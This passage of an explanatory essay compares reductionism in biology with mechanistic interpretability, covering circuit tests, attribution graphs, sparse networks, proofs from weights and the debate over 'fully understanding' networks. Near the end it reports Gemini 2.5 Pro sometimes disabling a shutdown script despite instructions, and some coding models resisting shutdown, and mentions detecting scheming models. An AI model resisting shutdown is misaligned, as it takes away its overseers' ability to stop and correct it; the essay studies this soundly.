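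To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues used the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. Call its average F. For the whole model M it was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. For the circuit C, they ablated every head outside it by setting its output to an average. They then applied three tests:

- *Faithfulness.* The circuit should do about as well as the model. The difference $|F(M) - F(C)|$ was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the original score.
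- *Completeness.* The circuit and the model should still match after the same set of heads K is removed from both, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every K. It was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But a search that picked heads one by one to widen the gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original score.
- *Minimality.* Every head in the circuit should make a difference, at least once certain other heads are gone. All of them did, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the original score.

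Completeness was the hardest criterion to meet. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads described below, came within 0.1 of the full model, but randomly removing components easily showed that it was incomplete. A circuit can therefore be very faithful and still omit much of what the model uses.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause errors. The model wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time with such a sentence, against 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit. Their account also covers only attention heads. The model also needs the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers to do the task, but they left the role of those neurons to later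 work.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applies the same approach to three larger models, each with three to four billion parameters. The prompt lists sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant ones and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and the model has to label a new sentence. About twenty heads write the class of each listed sentence (pleasant or unpleasant) into the activations at its label. About ninety others compare the class of the new sentence with these records and copy the labels that match.

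In one experiment, Gao and Gao replaced an earlier sentence with one from the other class but kept the original label. This shifted the model's preference by 2.87 on the same kind of logarithmic scale. A different sentence from the same class shifted it by only 0.08, so the heads seem to encode the class and little else that affects the answer. However, no head directly contributed more than 0.2, so the "parts" in this explanation are mostly groups of heads rather than single heads. The explanation also covers only a narrow task, sorting sentences into two classes.

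### Networks built to be explained

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few connections.

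The study used 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task with everything else in the network frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense networks that predicted code equally well.

The circuit that selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark.

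When Gao and colleagues ablated everything outside their circuits, the models could still do the tasks, but performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuits. The more convincing evidence came from a task about closing nested lists, where they could predict a failure in the intact network. The network estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens (words or symbols) average 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05. They therefore predicted that the network would treat a long nested list as flat, and it did close such lists with too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

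But these networks were built to have simple circuits, so the results show that some networks can be explained this way without showing that ordinary ones can. Mendel similarly chose to study traits that the environment hardly affects. For interpretation by hand, the team also picked three circuits that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with translators between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model switched quotation marks too.

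Later work has examined these networks in more detail rather than moving to much larger ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights one at a time, a far larger share than in a dense model. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is still hard to keep these networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

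### Attribution graphs and their coverage

Anthropic's attribution graphs are meant for ordinary commercial models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers train a *transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but imitates what a layer of neurons does instead of rebuilding its activations. They then replace the neurons with transcoder features to get a "replacement model". For each prompt, they add *error nodes* that make up the difference between the two models and copy the original model's attention patterns, so that the result matches the original exactly on that prompt. The graph traces which features influenced which.

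*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model output "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" promoted "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the real model, the output changed to "Sacramento". The model therefore used an intermediate step, although a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" was also active.

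By their own judgement, Lindsey and colleagues gained "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even these successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also measured how often a replacement model without error nodes chose the same next word as the original model. The best one for a small 18-layer model did so on half of a set of test prompts that left out the easiest words. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

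The graphs also don't explain attention. A model that has read "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally" will predict "Sally" when it reaches the word "Aunt" again. The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. The textbook account of cell survival has a similar gap, since it treats the outside signal as an input. In the graph, though, the omitted part is inside the system and is often the interesting one.

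Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted toward influential nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node. In a two-step chain where features supply 80% of the input at each step, completeness is 0.8 but replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

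One of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which changes how the transcoder divides its active features between layers, reports averages of 0.902 and 0.617 over 100 prompts. The models and prompts differ, so comparing the two results doesn't measure progress. Even in the newer result, more than a third of the influence cannot be traced through features alone.

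A high score doesn't guarantee understanding either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph keeping all of the model's own neurons has a perfect replacement score of 1.0, but nobody could read it. The parts that people do read may cover very little. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the circuits of sparse-autoencoder features that Marks and colleagues actually interpreted in earlier work had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

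The method has still spread quickly. Researchers from five organisations have described replications and extensions on the website Neuronpedia, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a model that also takes images. One weakness is that a transcoder describes only one version of a model. In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), researchers edited a single fact in a model and kept the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, but the completeness score fell by only 0.06, so someone who checked only completeness might not notice the mismatch.

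### Several circuits for one behaviour

Suppose that a circuit passes its tests. It still may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One of them computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, for example:

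$$(x \text{ OR } y) \text{ AND NOT } (x \text{ AND } y)$$

$$(x \text{ AND NOT } y) \text{ OR } (y \text{ AND NOT } x)$$

Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran its possible sub-networks separately and found 85 that got every answer right. For each of these, they listed the logic operations its neurons could be carrying out, and found about 536 consistent interpretations on average. This gives over 45,000 explanations of the same network.

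They also tried the opposite order, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched the steps of each. In a match, changing a step in the algorithm had to have the same effect as making the corresponding change to the network's activations. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The problem got worse in slightly larger networks, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

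These are toy networks, and training them on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. The test for circuits was also weaker than Wang and colleagues' tests, because it required only that a sub-network give the right answers by itself. The full network might not rely on that sub-network. A completeness test would catch some of these cases, and Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to justify leaving a component out. Their experiment is strong evidence against inferring how a network does a task from what a circuit can do by itself, but it doesn't show that stricter tests would fail too.

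The choice of test also matters for the indirect-object task. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. They replaced the activations of a set of heads with those from another sentence and checked whether the model then gave the other sentence's answer. In GPT-2 small, three heads were enough. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' count of 26, since a few heads can carry an answer that many others helped compute. But it means that "the circuit for this task" is not well defined until someone specifies the test.

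He and colleagues repeated the search in five other models with the same architecture. These five differed from one another only in the random numbers used in training. Two heads were enough in each, though some needed three at a stricter threshold. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. This is multiple realization between networks, whereas Méloux and colleagues found several explanations of a single network.

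Different models may still have something in common to explain. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes a search for small patterns of activation, rather than particular heads, in six language models that do the indirect-object task. Reversing the pattern reversed the answer in every model. Gao and Gao likewise found the same steps in all three of their models, with different heads in each role. Kitcher's view of segregation fits these results well, because the general explanation describes what the parts do without specifying which parts do it.

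### Components that compensate

Wang and colleagues met another obstacle when they ablated all the name movers at once. These heads copied "Mary" to the output, so the model should have failed without them. Its score dropped by only 5% because other heads, which they called *backup name movers*, took over. Wang and colleagues guessed that the model learned this because its training switched off random parts of the network, but they didn't test the idea.

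Part of the effect has a simpler cause. GPT-2 small also has two negative heads, which normally push against the name that the name movers promote. Without the name movers, these heads have less to push against, so they suppress the right answer less. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the two heads account for 39% of the compensation, and the backup heads work differently. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether "self-repair" is the right description, since weaker suppression can look like a repair. Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads that push against the most recent label. Ablating them nearly tripled the model's preference for the right label but also left the model biased towards the most recent one.

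Compensation also occurs outside this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports it for many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B, measured on a million tokens of ordinary text. It was usually imperfect, so ablation still had a small effect. But researchers who judge a head only by the effect of removing it will often underestimate its importance, and would conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

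The name movers meet Kaiser's third mark, "parts in isolation", fairly well. This mark rules out anything that researchers can discover only by studying the parts inside their original system. Wang and colleagues took the representation of a name from early in the network and multiplied it by a name mover's weights, without running the layers in between. The same name was among the top five outputs over 95% of the time, so they could see, without watching the head work in the full network, that it copies names.

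The backup heads are a harder case. Unlike a protein, whose behaviour can change in a new environment, a head has fixed weights and computes the same function wherever it runs. Ablating the name movers changes the backup heads' input but not their function. A researcher could therefore in principle learn everything about the backup heads in isolation, but in practice would need to know which inputs to try, and those come from the rest of the network with the name movers missing. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only by ablating the name movers in the full model. Before the ablation, four of the eight closely resembled name movers, but the other four behaved differently, and one of them seemed to copy the subject instead. The explanation of how the network normally copies a name is therefore reductive by Kaiser's standard, but the explanation of how it compensates for missing name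 movers is reductive only in principle.

### Proofs from the weights

Ablations and other interventions provide evidence for an explanation but do not deduce it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to deduce a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights. They trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had a single attention head, which gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, then copied what it attended to.

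The simplest proof is to run a network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but it requires no understanding of the network and would be infeasible for a large model. Knowledge of the mechanism allows shorter proofs. For example, because of the structure of these networks, it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers, since success on those guarantees success on the related inputs. An even shorter proof also uses how attention grows with the size of the number.

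| Proof | Length (arithmetic operations) | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also use how attention grows with the number | About 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding two effects | About 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is another 16 times shorter, and its guarantee is a further 25 points lower. The guarantee weakens because a proof must cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was generally stronger when the network fitted their explanation more closely. A proof can therefore test an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations*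 (2025) recommends using proofs this way, citing later work on proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

The main difficulty is that small errors add up. In these networks, the pattern that makes larger numbers attract more attention is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the same table. Although this makes the weaker patterns seem safe to ignore, the table is the product of several tables of weights. Simplifying each of those separately, and assuming the errors combine in the worst possible way, makes the guarantee useless. The actual errors mostly don't combine that way, but Gross and colleagues couldn't find a short argument for why not, and suspect that often none exists. Their networks had only one layer, and this would be a serious problem for networks with dozens.

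He and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee and can therefore study much larger models. Their method certifies a claim, such as "these three heads carry the answer", with a fixed risk α of being wrong. A method that is sure to certify a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least this many interventions:

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

Here D\* measures the average information one intervention provides for distinguishing the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If α is 5% and D\* is 0.01, the minimum is about 300 interventions. If D\* is zero, no number of interventions is enough. The researchers certified 220 of 223 claims about models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, but these are statistical conclusions from experiments, and nobody has deduced them from the weights.

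### Explanations without a theory

The indirect-object circuit, Gao and Gao's circuit and the circuit for closing strings are all explanatory reductions. Each explains something a network does by what its parts do, and each predicted the results of interventions. All three are incomplete, to different degrees, but the explanation of recombination is also incomplete, since it doesn't specify how often two particular alleles will separate.

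Attribution graphs are a less clear case, because transcoder features are parts of the replacement model and not of the network. By Sarkar's criteria, the step from Dallas to Texas to Austin is closer to linkage analysis, which uses an abstract hierarchy, than to the molecular account of the *lac* operon. It explains the network's answer only as far as interventions in the real network confirm it, as the one that switched the answer to "Sacramento" did. Each graph also explains one answer to one prompt, whereas the circuits explain a behaviour that a network repeats across many prompts.

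None of these results is a theory reduction. Gross and colleagues come closest, since their conclusion follows logically from the weights. They also hardly need bridge principles, because accuracy is defined by a network's outputs. But they deduce only a single fact about each network, such as that it is right at least 95% of the time, and a fact like that is not a theory. Their longest proof also deduces the accuracy without explaining it, whereas biologists have explained recombination without deducing it.

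A theory reduction would need general laws about what networks do, which researchers could derive from facts about weights. The best candidate for such a law is Gao and Gao's formula for how much attention their label-reading heads give to matching labels. With constants fitted on prompts with twelve examples, the formula correctly predicted what happens in two models when each label appears only once. But Gao and Gao fitted the constants to the heads' observed behaviour instead of deriving them from the weights, and the same constants failed on longer prompts. For now, Hull and Kitcher's objection about missing theories applies at least as well to neural networks as to genetics.

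## Whether any of the three claims implies another

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are no "straightforward entailment relations" between the three claims, although many people tacitly assume that there are. For example, a biologist might argue that organisms are only molecules, so biologists should study molecules, or that molecular research keeps succeeding, so molecules must explain everything.

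A single case in which one claim is true and another false shows that the first does not imply the second. Defenders of the inference can usually make it valid by adding a premise, but then they have to show that the premise is true.

### From composition to method

Even if molecules determine everything an organism does, studying them may be a bad way to start looking for the causes of a trait. Researchers found the enzyme behind wrinkled peas by starting from the trait. Similarly, although a language model consists of simple units, the linear probe detected harmful intent better than the features of a sparse autoencoder did.

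Microbiologists who study virulence, the degree to which a microbe causes disease, disagree about method in the same way. Kaiser describes a strategy of identifying each of the microbe's harmful characteristics independently of the others and of the host's condition. Some microbiologists question whether this strategy can explain how virulence varies from host to host, though none of them doubts that microbes are made of molecules.

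Ontological reductionism implies methodological reductionism only with an added premise about research, such as that the lowest-level parts are easy to measure and behave the same way when separated. This premise is true of only some systems, and knowing that a system has parts isn't enough to tell whether it is one of them.

Rosenberg (2001), in *Reductionism in a Historical Science*, derives the method from the claim about explanation instead. If science aims at explanation, and molecular explanations are more complete than others, then biologists should look for molecular explanations. He adds that those who want complete explanations will "eventually" have to be molecular biologists. This is a better argument, but it is about where research should end up, not where it should start, which is the concern of methodological reductionism. Nagel himself warned that premature attempts at reduction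 could hold a science back.

### From composition to explanation

In his 2006 book *Darwinian Reductionism*, Rosenberg made the best-known case for this inference. Most philosophers of biology accept *physicalism*, in his sense that the physical facts fix all the biological facts, but deny that molecular biology can explain everything in biology. He called this combination an "unstable equilibrium". Kaiser shows that his argument needs more than physicalism. In outline, it goes:

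1. The physical facts fix all the biological facts.
2. The molecular processes underlying a biological phenomenon are therefore always causally relevant to it.
3. An adequate explanation must include everything that is causally relevant.
4. An explanation that leaves out the molecules is therefore inadequate until molecular biology completes it.

Kaiser accepts the first step but rejects the third. She seems right, because what belongs in an explanation depends on the question. The wrinkled pea would not have grown without water, so water is causally relevant to it. But if someone asks why this pea is wrinkled while the one beside it in the pod is round, water is not part of the answer, because both peas had it.

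Rosenberg objects that explanations become subjective if they depend on people's questions. But the question only determines what needs explaining. The correct answer to why the two peas differ is the same whoever asks.

Rosenberg mainly argues against Kitcher's view that the pairing and separation of chromosomes explains Mendel's rules better than a long list of molecular arrangements would. He replies that if the only trouble with the list is that no human can keep it in mind, then antireductionism is a claim "about biologists, not about biology". He calls this view "explanatory Protagoreanism", after the Greek philosopher Protagoras, who held that man is the measure of all things. He also points out that limits on what people can grasp have often turned out to be temporary.

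Kitcher, however, complained that the list doesn't show what its entries have in common. Rosenberg replies that natural selection favoured each of them for making chromosomes pair and separate, so a reader with a good enough memory could use the list as an explanation. But "making chromosomes pair and separate" is Kitcher's own description, so Rosenberg needs the higher-level account to say what the molecular entries have in common.

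A more general reply is that researchers may be unable to explain what is derivable in principle. Someone with unlimited memory and computing power might deduce the shape of a pea from its molecules, although even she would need to know which arrangements of molecules count as "wrinkled". A biologist without those powers would still lack an explanation. Robert's *Embryology, Epigenesis, and Evolution* opens with a remark to this effect by the biologist Sydney Brenner, who wrote in 1974 that it is not good enough to say that an embryo develops by switching the right genes on and off at the right times. He called such answers "absolutely true, absolutely vacuous statements".

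Rosenberg and Kaplan, in *How to reconcile physicalism and antireductionism about biology*, argue that this reply is not enough for antireductionists. Both sides already agree that, given human interests and limitations, molecular biology may not improve on some non-molecular explanations. Antireductionists, they say, make a stronger claim about which facts exist. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that biology would stay independent of molecular biology even for a being with no cognitive limits. But if epistemic reductionism is about knowledge that researchers have or could get, the point both sides accept is enough to show that physicalism can be true while epistemic reductionism is false.

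Rosenberg also relies on the premise that explanations require laws, and he thinks that biology's only laws are those of natural selection. Weber (2007), in *Critical notice*, offers nerve impulses as a counterexample. The same Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe nerve impulses in many species, even though the impulses depend on ion channels, pores in the cell membrane whose structure varies. Weber thinks that the equations follow from physical laws together with facts about this type of system, so he is not defending antireductionism here. His example suggests only that biology can have general explanations that cover several molecular structures and don't mention natural selection.

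Some explanations use higher-level facts to explain lower-level ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of how the aortic arch, the bend in the body's main artery, becomes asymmetrical in an embryo. Gene activity changes the structure of the arteries, which changes the flow of blood. The new flow then changes gene activity, and that produces the asymmetry. A biologist can explain the later gene activity by the flow of blood and still accept that blood consists of molecules.

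### From successful methods to explanation

Reductionists also cite the track record of molecular research. Rosenberg (1997), in *Reductionism Redux*, argues that antireductionists cannot accommodate the research strategy and findings of molecular developmental biology. One of his later examples is the buckeye butterfly, whose eyelike wing spots can draw a predator's attack to a part of the wing that the butterfly can survive losing. In his view, this benefit explains only how the spots could have evolved and leaves out the causal steps.

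Molecular biologists supplied some of them. They already knew genes that control wing development in fruit flies, and they found closely related genes in the buckeye. One of these, *distal-less*, is active at the centre of each future eyespot. If researchers kill the cells there, no eyespot forms, and if they transplant the cells to another part of the wing, an eyespot forms around them.

This is a success for molecular biology that the story about predators could not have provided. But it does not show that everything relevant is molecular. In the last two experiments, the researchers manipulated groups of cells and left the rest of the wing as it was.

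Robert's warning about genetic experiments is relevant here. He thinks it is legitimate to keep the background constant, but an experiment cannot measure the influence of something that never varies in it. Suppose that the length of a limb is

$$L = g \times c$$

where $g$ is the activity of a gene and $c$ is some property of the surrounding tissue. Every animal in the laboratory has $c = 2$. Normal animals have $g = 1$, so their limbs have length 2. When researchers disable the gene, $g$ becomes 0 and so does the length. Now suppose instead that the tissue makes no difference and the true formula is $L = 2g$. The experiment would give exactly the same results, 2 and 0. To tell the two formulas apart, someone has to change $c$. At $c = 1$, a normal animal would have a limb of length 1 by the first formula and 2 by the second.

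A reductionist can answer that the tissue consists of molecules too, so molecular biologists will eventually explain its influence. They may well find more molecules that matter. But the reductionist set out to prove that a molecular account of the tissue will explain its influence, so can't assume this in advance. Nor does it follow from the fact that the tissue consists of molecules, for the reasons Kaiser gives.

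### A microprocessor as a test case

When a method doesn't explain how a living thing works, it is hard to know whether the method has failed or researchers just need more data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 chip used in early home computers.

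Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, were connected, and used this to build a simulation accurate enough to run real games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, including the state of every transistor.

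In one experiment, they damaged the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study damage to parts of the brain. They forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of damaging the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games failed | 1,560 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| No game failed | 1,565 |

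(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

A neuroscientist who saw only these results might conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform simple functions, such as helping to add two numbers, and none is specialized for a game. Presumably a game failed if its start-up code needed an operation that the damaged transistor supported. Testing other games could have made different transistors look specialized. Robert's argument applies here too, because the experiment varied the transistors but used the same three programs throughout.

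The other methods also gave mixed results. Some transistors' activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions of the chip found some real connections and missed others. Another analysis identified the chip's clock signal but revealed little about how the chip processes information.

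Jonas and Kording conclude that these methods can find interesting structure in the data but still fall well short of an explanation, however much data there is. They advise caution about applying this conclusion to brains, which differ from chips in many ways. They also suggest that damaging a transistor would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and that researchers who knew that chips contain adders could have looked for one.

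The study is strong evidence against inferring explanation from composition and method together. The chip consists only of its physical parts, and Jonas and Kording could observe and alter every transistor, but their experiments did not explain how it works. The study is not evidence against explanatory reduction, however, because engineers already had a reductive explanation of the chip that these methods failed to find. Transistors make up logic gates, which make up adders, which belong to the unit that does the chip's arithmetic.

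### Neural networks without a textbook

No engineer has a similar account of a large neural network, because its weights come from training rather than from a designer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call networks "an exemplar of the pitfalls of reductionism". Researchers know every weight, can repeat any experiment exactly and can alter any activation at will. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a biologist who knows the precise reactions in every cell of the body. In their view, we understand each part of the network but not the system.

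We understand each part of a neural network in the sense that we know the arithmetic each neuron performs. But we often don't know what a neuron contributes to the network's behaviour, especially if it is polysemantic. So someone who thinks that networks can be explained by their parts can reply that researchers don't yet understand what the parts contribute, or haven't yet found the right parts.

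Their observation shows that a complete description of a system's components and connections does not automatically explain the system. But it doesn't show that explanation in terms of parts is impossible, and the circuits researchers have found suggest that it sometimes succeeds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't think it impossible either. They compare the features researchers look for to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. They also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms a network learns when it generalizes, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They think interpretability cannot succeed unless this is true. They would not need the conjecture if a network's being made of parts implied that people could explain it in terms of those parts.

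### From failed explanation back to composition

Kaiser points out that a reductive explanation of a particular thing is false unless the thing has the parts it mentions. For example, ATP synthase is an enzyme that makes the molecule cells use to carry energy, and biologists explain how it works by its two regions and their subunits. If it had no such subunits, the explanation would be wrong. Inferring that a thing has certain parts because they correctly explain it is better than inferring, as some people do, that a whole must contain something more because explanations in terms of parts keep failing.

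So a successful reductive explanation implies something about composition, but less than the full ontological claim. It implies that the enzyme has these parts and that they interact as described. It doesn't imply that the cell contains nothing else, so a vitalist could accept the explanation and still hold that a special force drives other processes in the cell.

A failed explanation implies even less. Kaiser traces the failures of reductive methods to how systems are organized. Some systems interact so closely with their surroundings that nobody can study them separately, and others have parts that depend on one another too much to be separated. Such systems can still consist entirely of physical parts. The microprocessor is an even clearer case, because nobody could doubt what it is made of, yet the methods failed on it.

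Some critics of interpretability give a more general reason to expect failure. A system is *computationally irreducible* if no simplified model can predict its future state, so the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. The Earth's orbit doesn't meet this definition, because astronomers can calculate the Earth's position far into the future without simulating every moment in between. The ecologist Brian Beckage and colleagues argue that ecosystems are often computationally irreducible. The 2022 online essay *The limited upside of interpretability* extended the idea to advanced AI systems acting in the world, and concluded that studying their circuits probably won't provide the predictions that a reliable safety plan needs.

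Even if this is right, it counts against the ontological claim no more than weak emergence does. It also doesn't mean that nobody can explain the system. Beckage and colleagues say that people can often explain, in hindsight, ecosystem behaviour that they could not have predicted. According to the essay, simplified models can still make reliable predictions of limited scope. One commenter replied that knowing a system's details might help people make such predictions. Nobody can predict the exact moves of the game-playing program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Gross and colleagues' shorter proofs about accuracy are a small example of such knowledge helping with real networks.

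The evidence that AI systems are irreducible is also weak. The essay relies mainly on an analogy with ecosystems and brains, and on the troubles of the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from the bottom up. Hundreds of neuroscientists boycotted the project, but one prominent critic called its main goal "radically premature", which is an objection to its timing and doesn't show that the brain is irreducible. The argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone will predict everything an AI system does by studying its parts, but a much weaker reason to doubt that people can explain particular behaviours.

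A formal result has similar limits. In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) define reverse engineering as producing a short description of a system. For any behaviour someone might want from the system, the description must provide the smallest set of changes that would produce it. They prove that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm can meet this definition for every system. The proof does not rule out algorithms that work for some systems, and they give solutions for several simple ones, including a toy network based on the brain's reward circuit.

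## What "fully understanding" a network has been taken to mean

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to aim at "fully understanding" neural networks. Two of the best-known statements, both from December 2025, are by Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's study of sparse circuits, and by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. Neither defines the phrase exactly. Researchers disagree partly because they use the phrase to mean different things, and partly because some arguments start from one reductionist claim and end with another.

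### Three positions

Earlier that year, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued against bottom-up work in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They described today's AI models as complex systems, with huge numbers of components and weak connections between them. Scientists who study such systems usually start from higher-level properties. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted interpretability researchers to work top-down too, starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, as in representation engineering. They added that people probably couldn't grasp a bottom-up explanation of a large model anyway, and that more than a decade of work had produced almost nothing.

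Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers this kind of scepticism by listing cases in which analysing networks led to better ones. For example, the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, led to improvements in another type of language model. On safety, however, he mostly concedes the point. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

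Leo Gao defends the ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that some hypotheses about a model are hard to tell apart by observing only its behaviour, such as whether it is scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developers don't share). He compares the problem to finding a bug in a program. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess at the rest, or use a debugger to inspect the program's internal state and discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and argues that someone who knows why a safety technique works can better predict when it will fail than someone who found it by trial and error.

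Leo Gao says he has no watertight definition of full understanding, but he thinks researchers can measure progress without one. For instance, they can write an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to predict the feature's activations, replace the real values in the model with those predictions, and check whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he can think of. Those scores leave plenty of room for progress but don't show how far the methods are from full understanding, so researchers have to use weaker tests.

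In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team explain that they gave up on complete reverse engineering because they were disappointed with the field's progress, including their own, and because most existing methods worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, which occurs in large models that use tools and reason at length. They now choose a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, find a *proxy task* that measures progress towards it on today's models, and try the simplest methods first.

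One of their examples doesn't involve components. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in an environment with a script that would shut it down. Sometimes it disabled the script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was trying to follow two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same fix.

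The positions in the two December posts are closer than their titles suggest. Leo Gao writes that full understanding may be impossible. Nanda's team do not rule it out, and they do not want work on it to stop, calling that work one bet among several. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six orientations in the field, and lists when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem.

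### Five readings

People in this debate use "full understanding" in at least five ways:

- *Complete specification.* Someone has a full description of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as a computer program.
- *A role for every component.* Someone can describe what each part of the network contributes.
- *An answer to any question.* Given enough time, a person can work out the answer to whatever someone asks about the network.
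- *Assurance.* A person can also show that nothing hidden in the network would overturn the answer.
- *General principles.* Researchers know things about networks that carry over from one to another.

A network's weights and architecture specify it completely, but nobody in the debate counts having them as understanding the network. Understanding therefore requires a description that is shorter or clearer than the weights, though it is hard to say how much shorter, or clearer to whom. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

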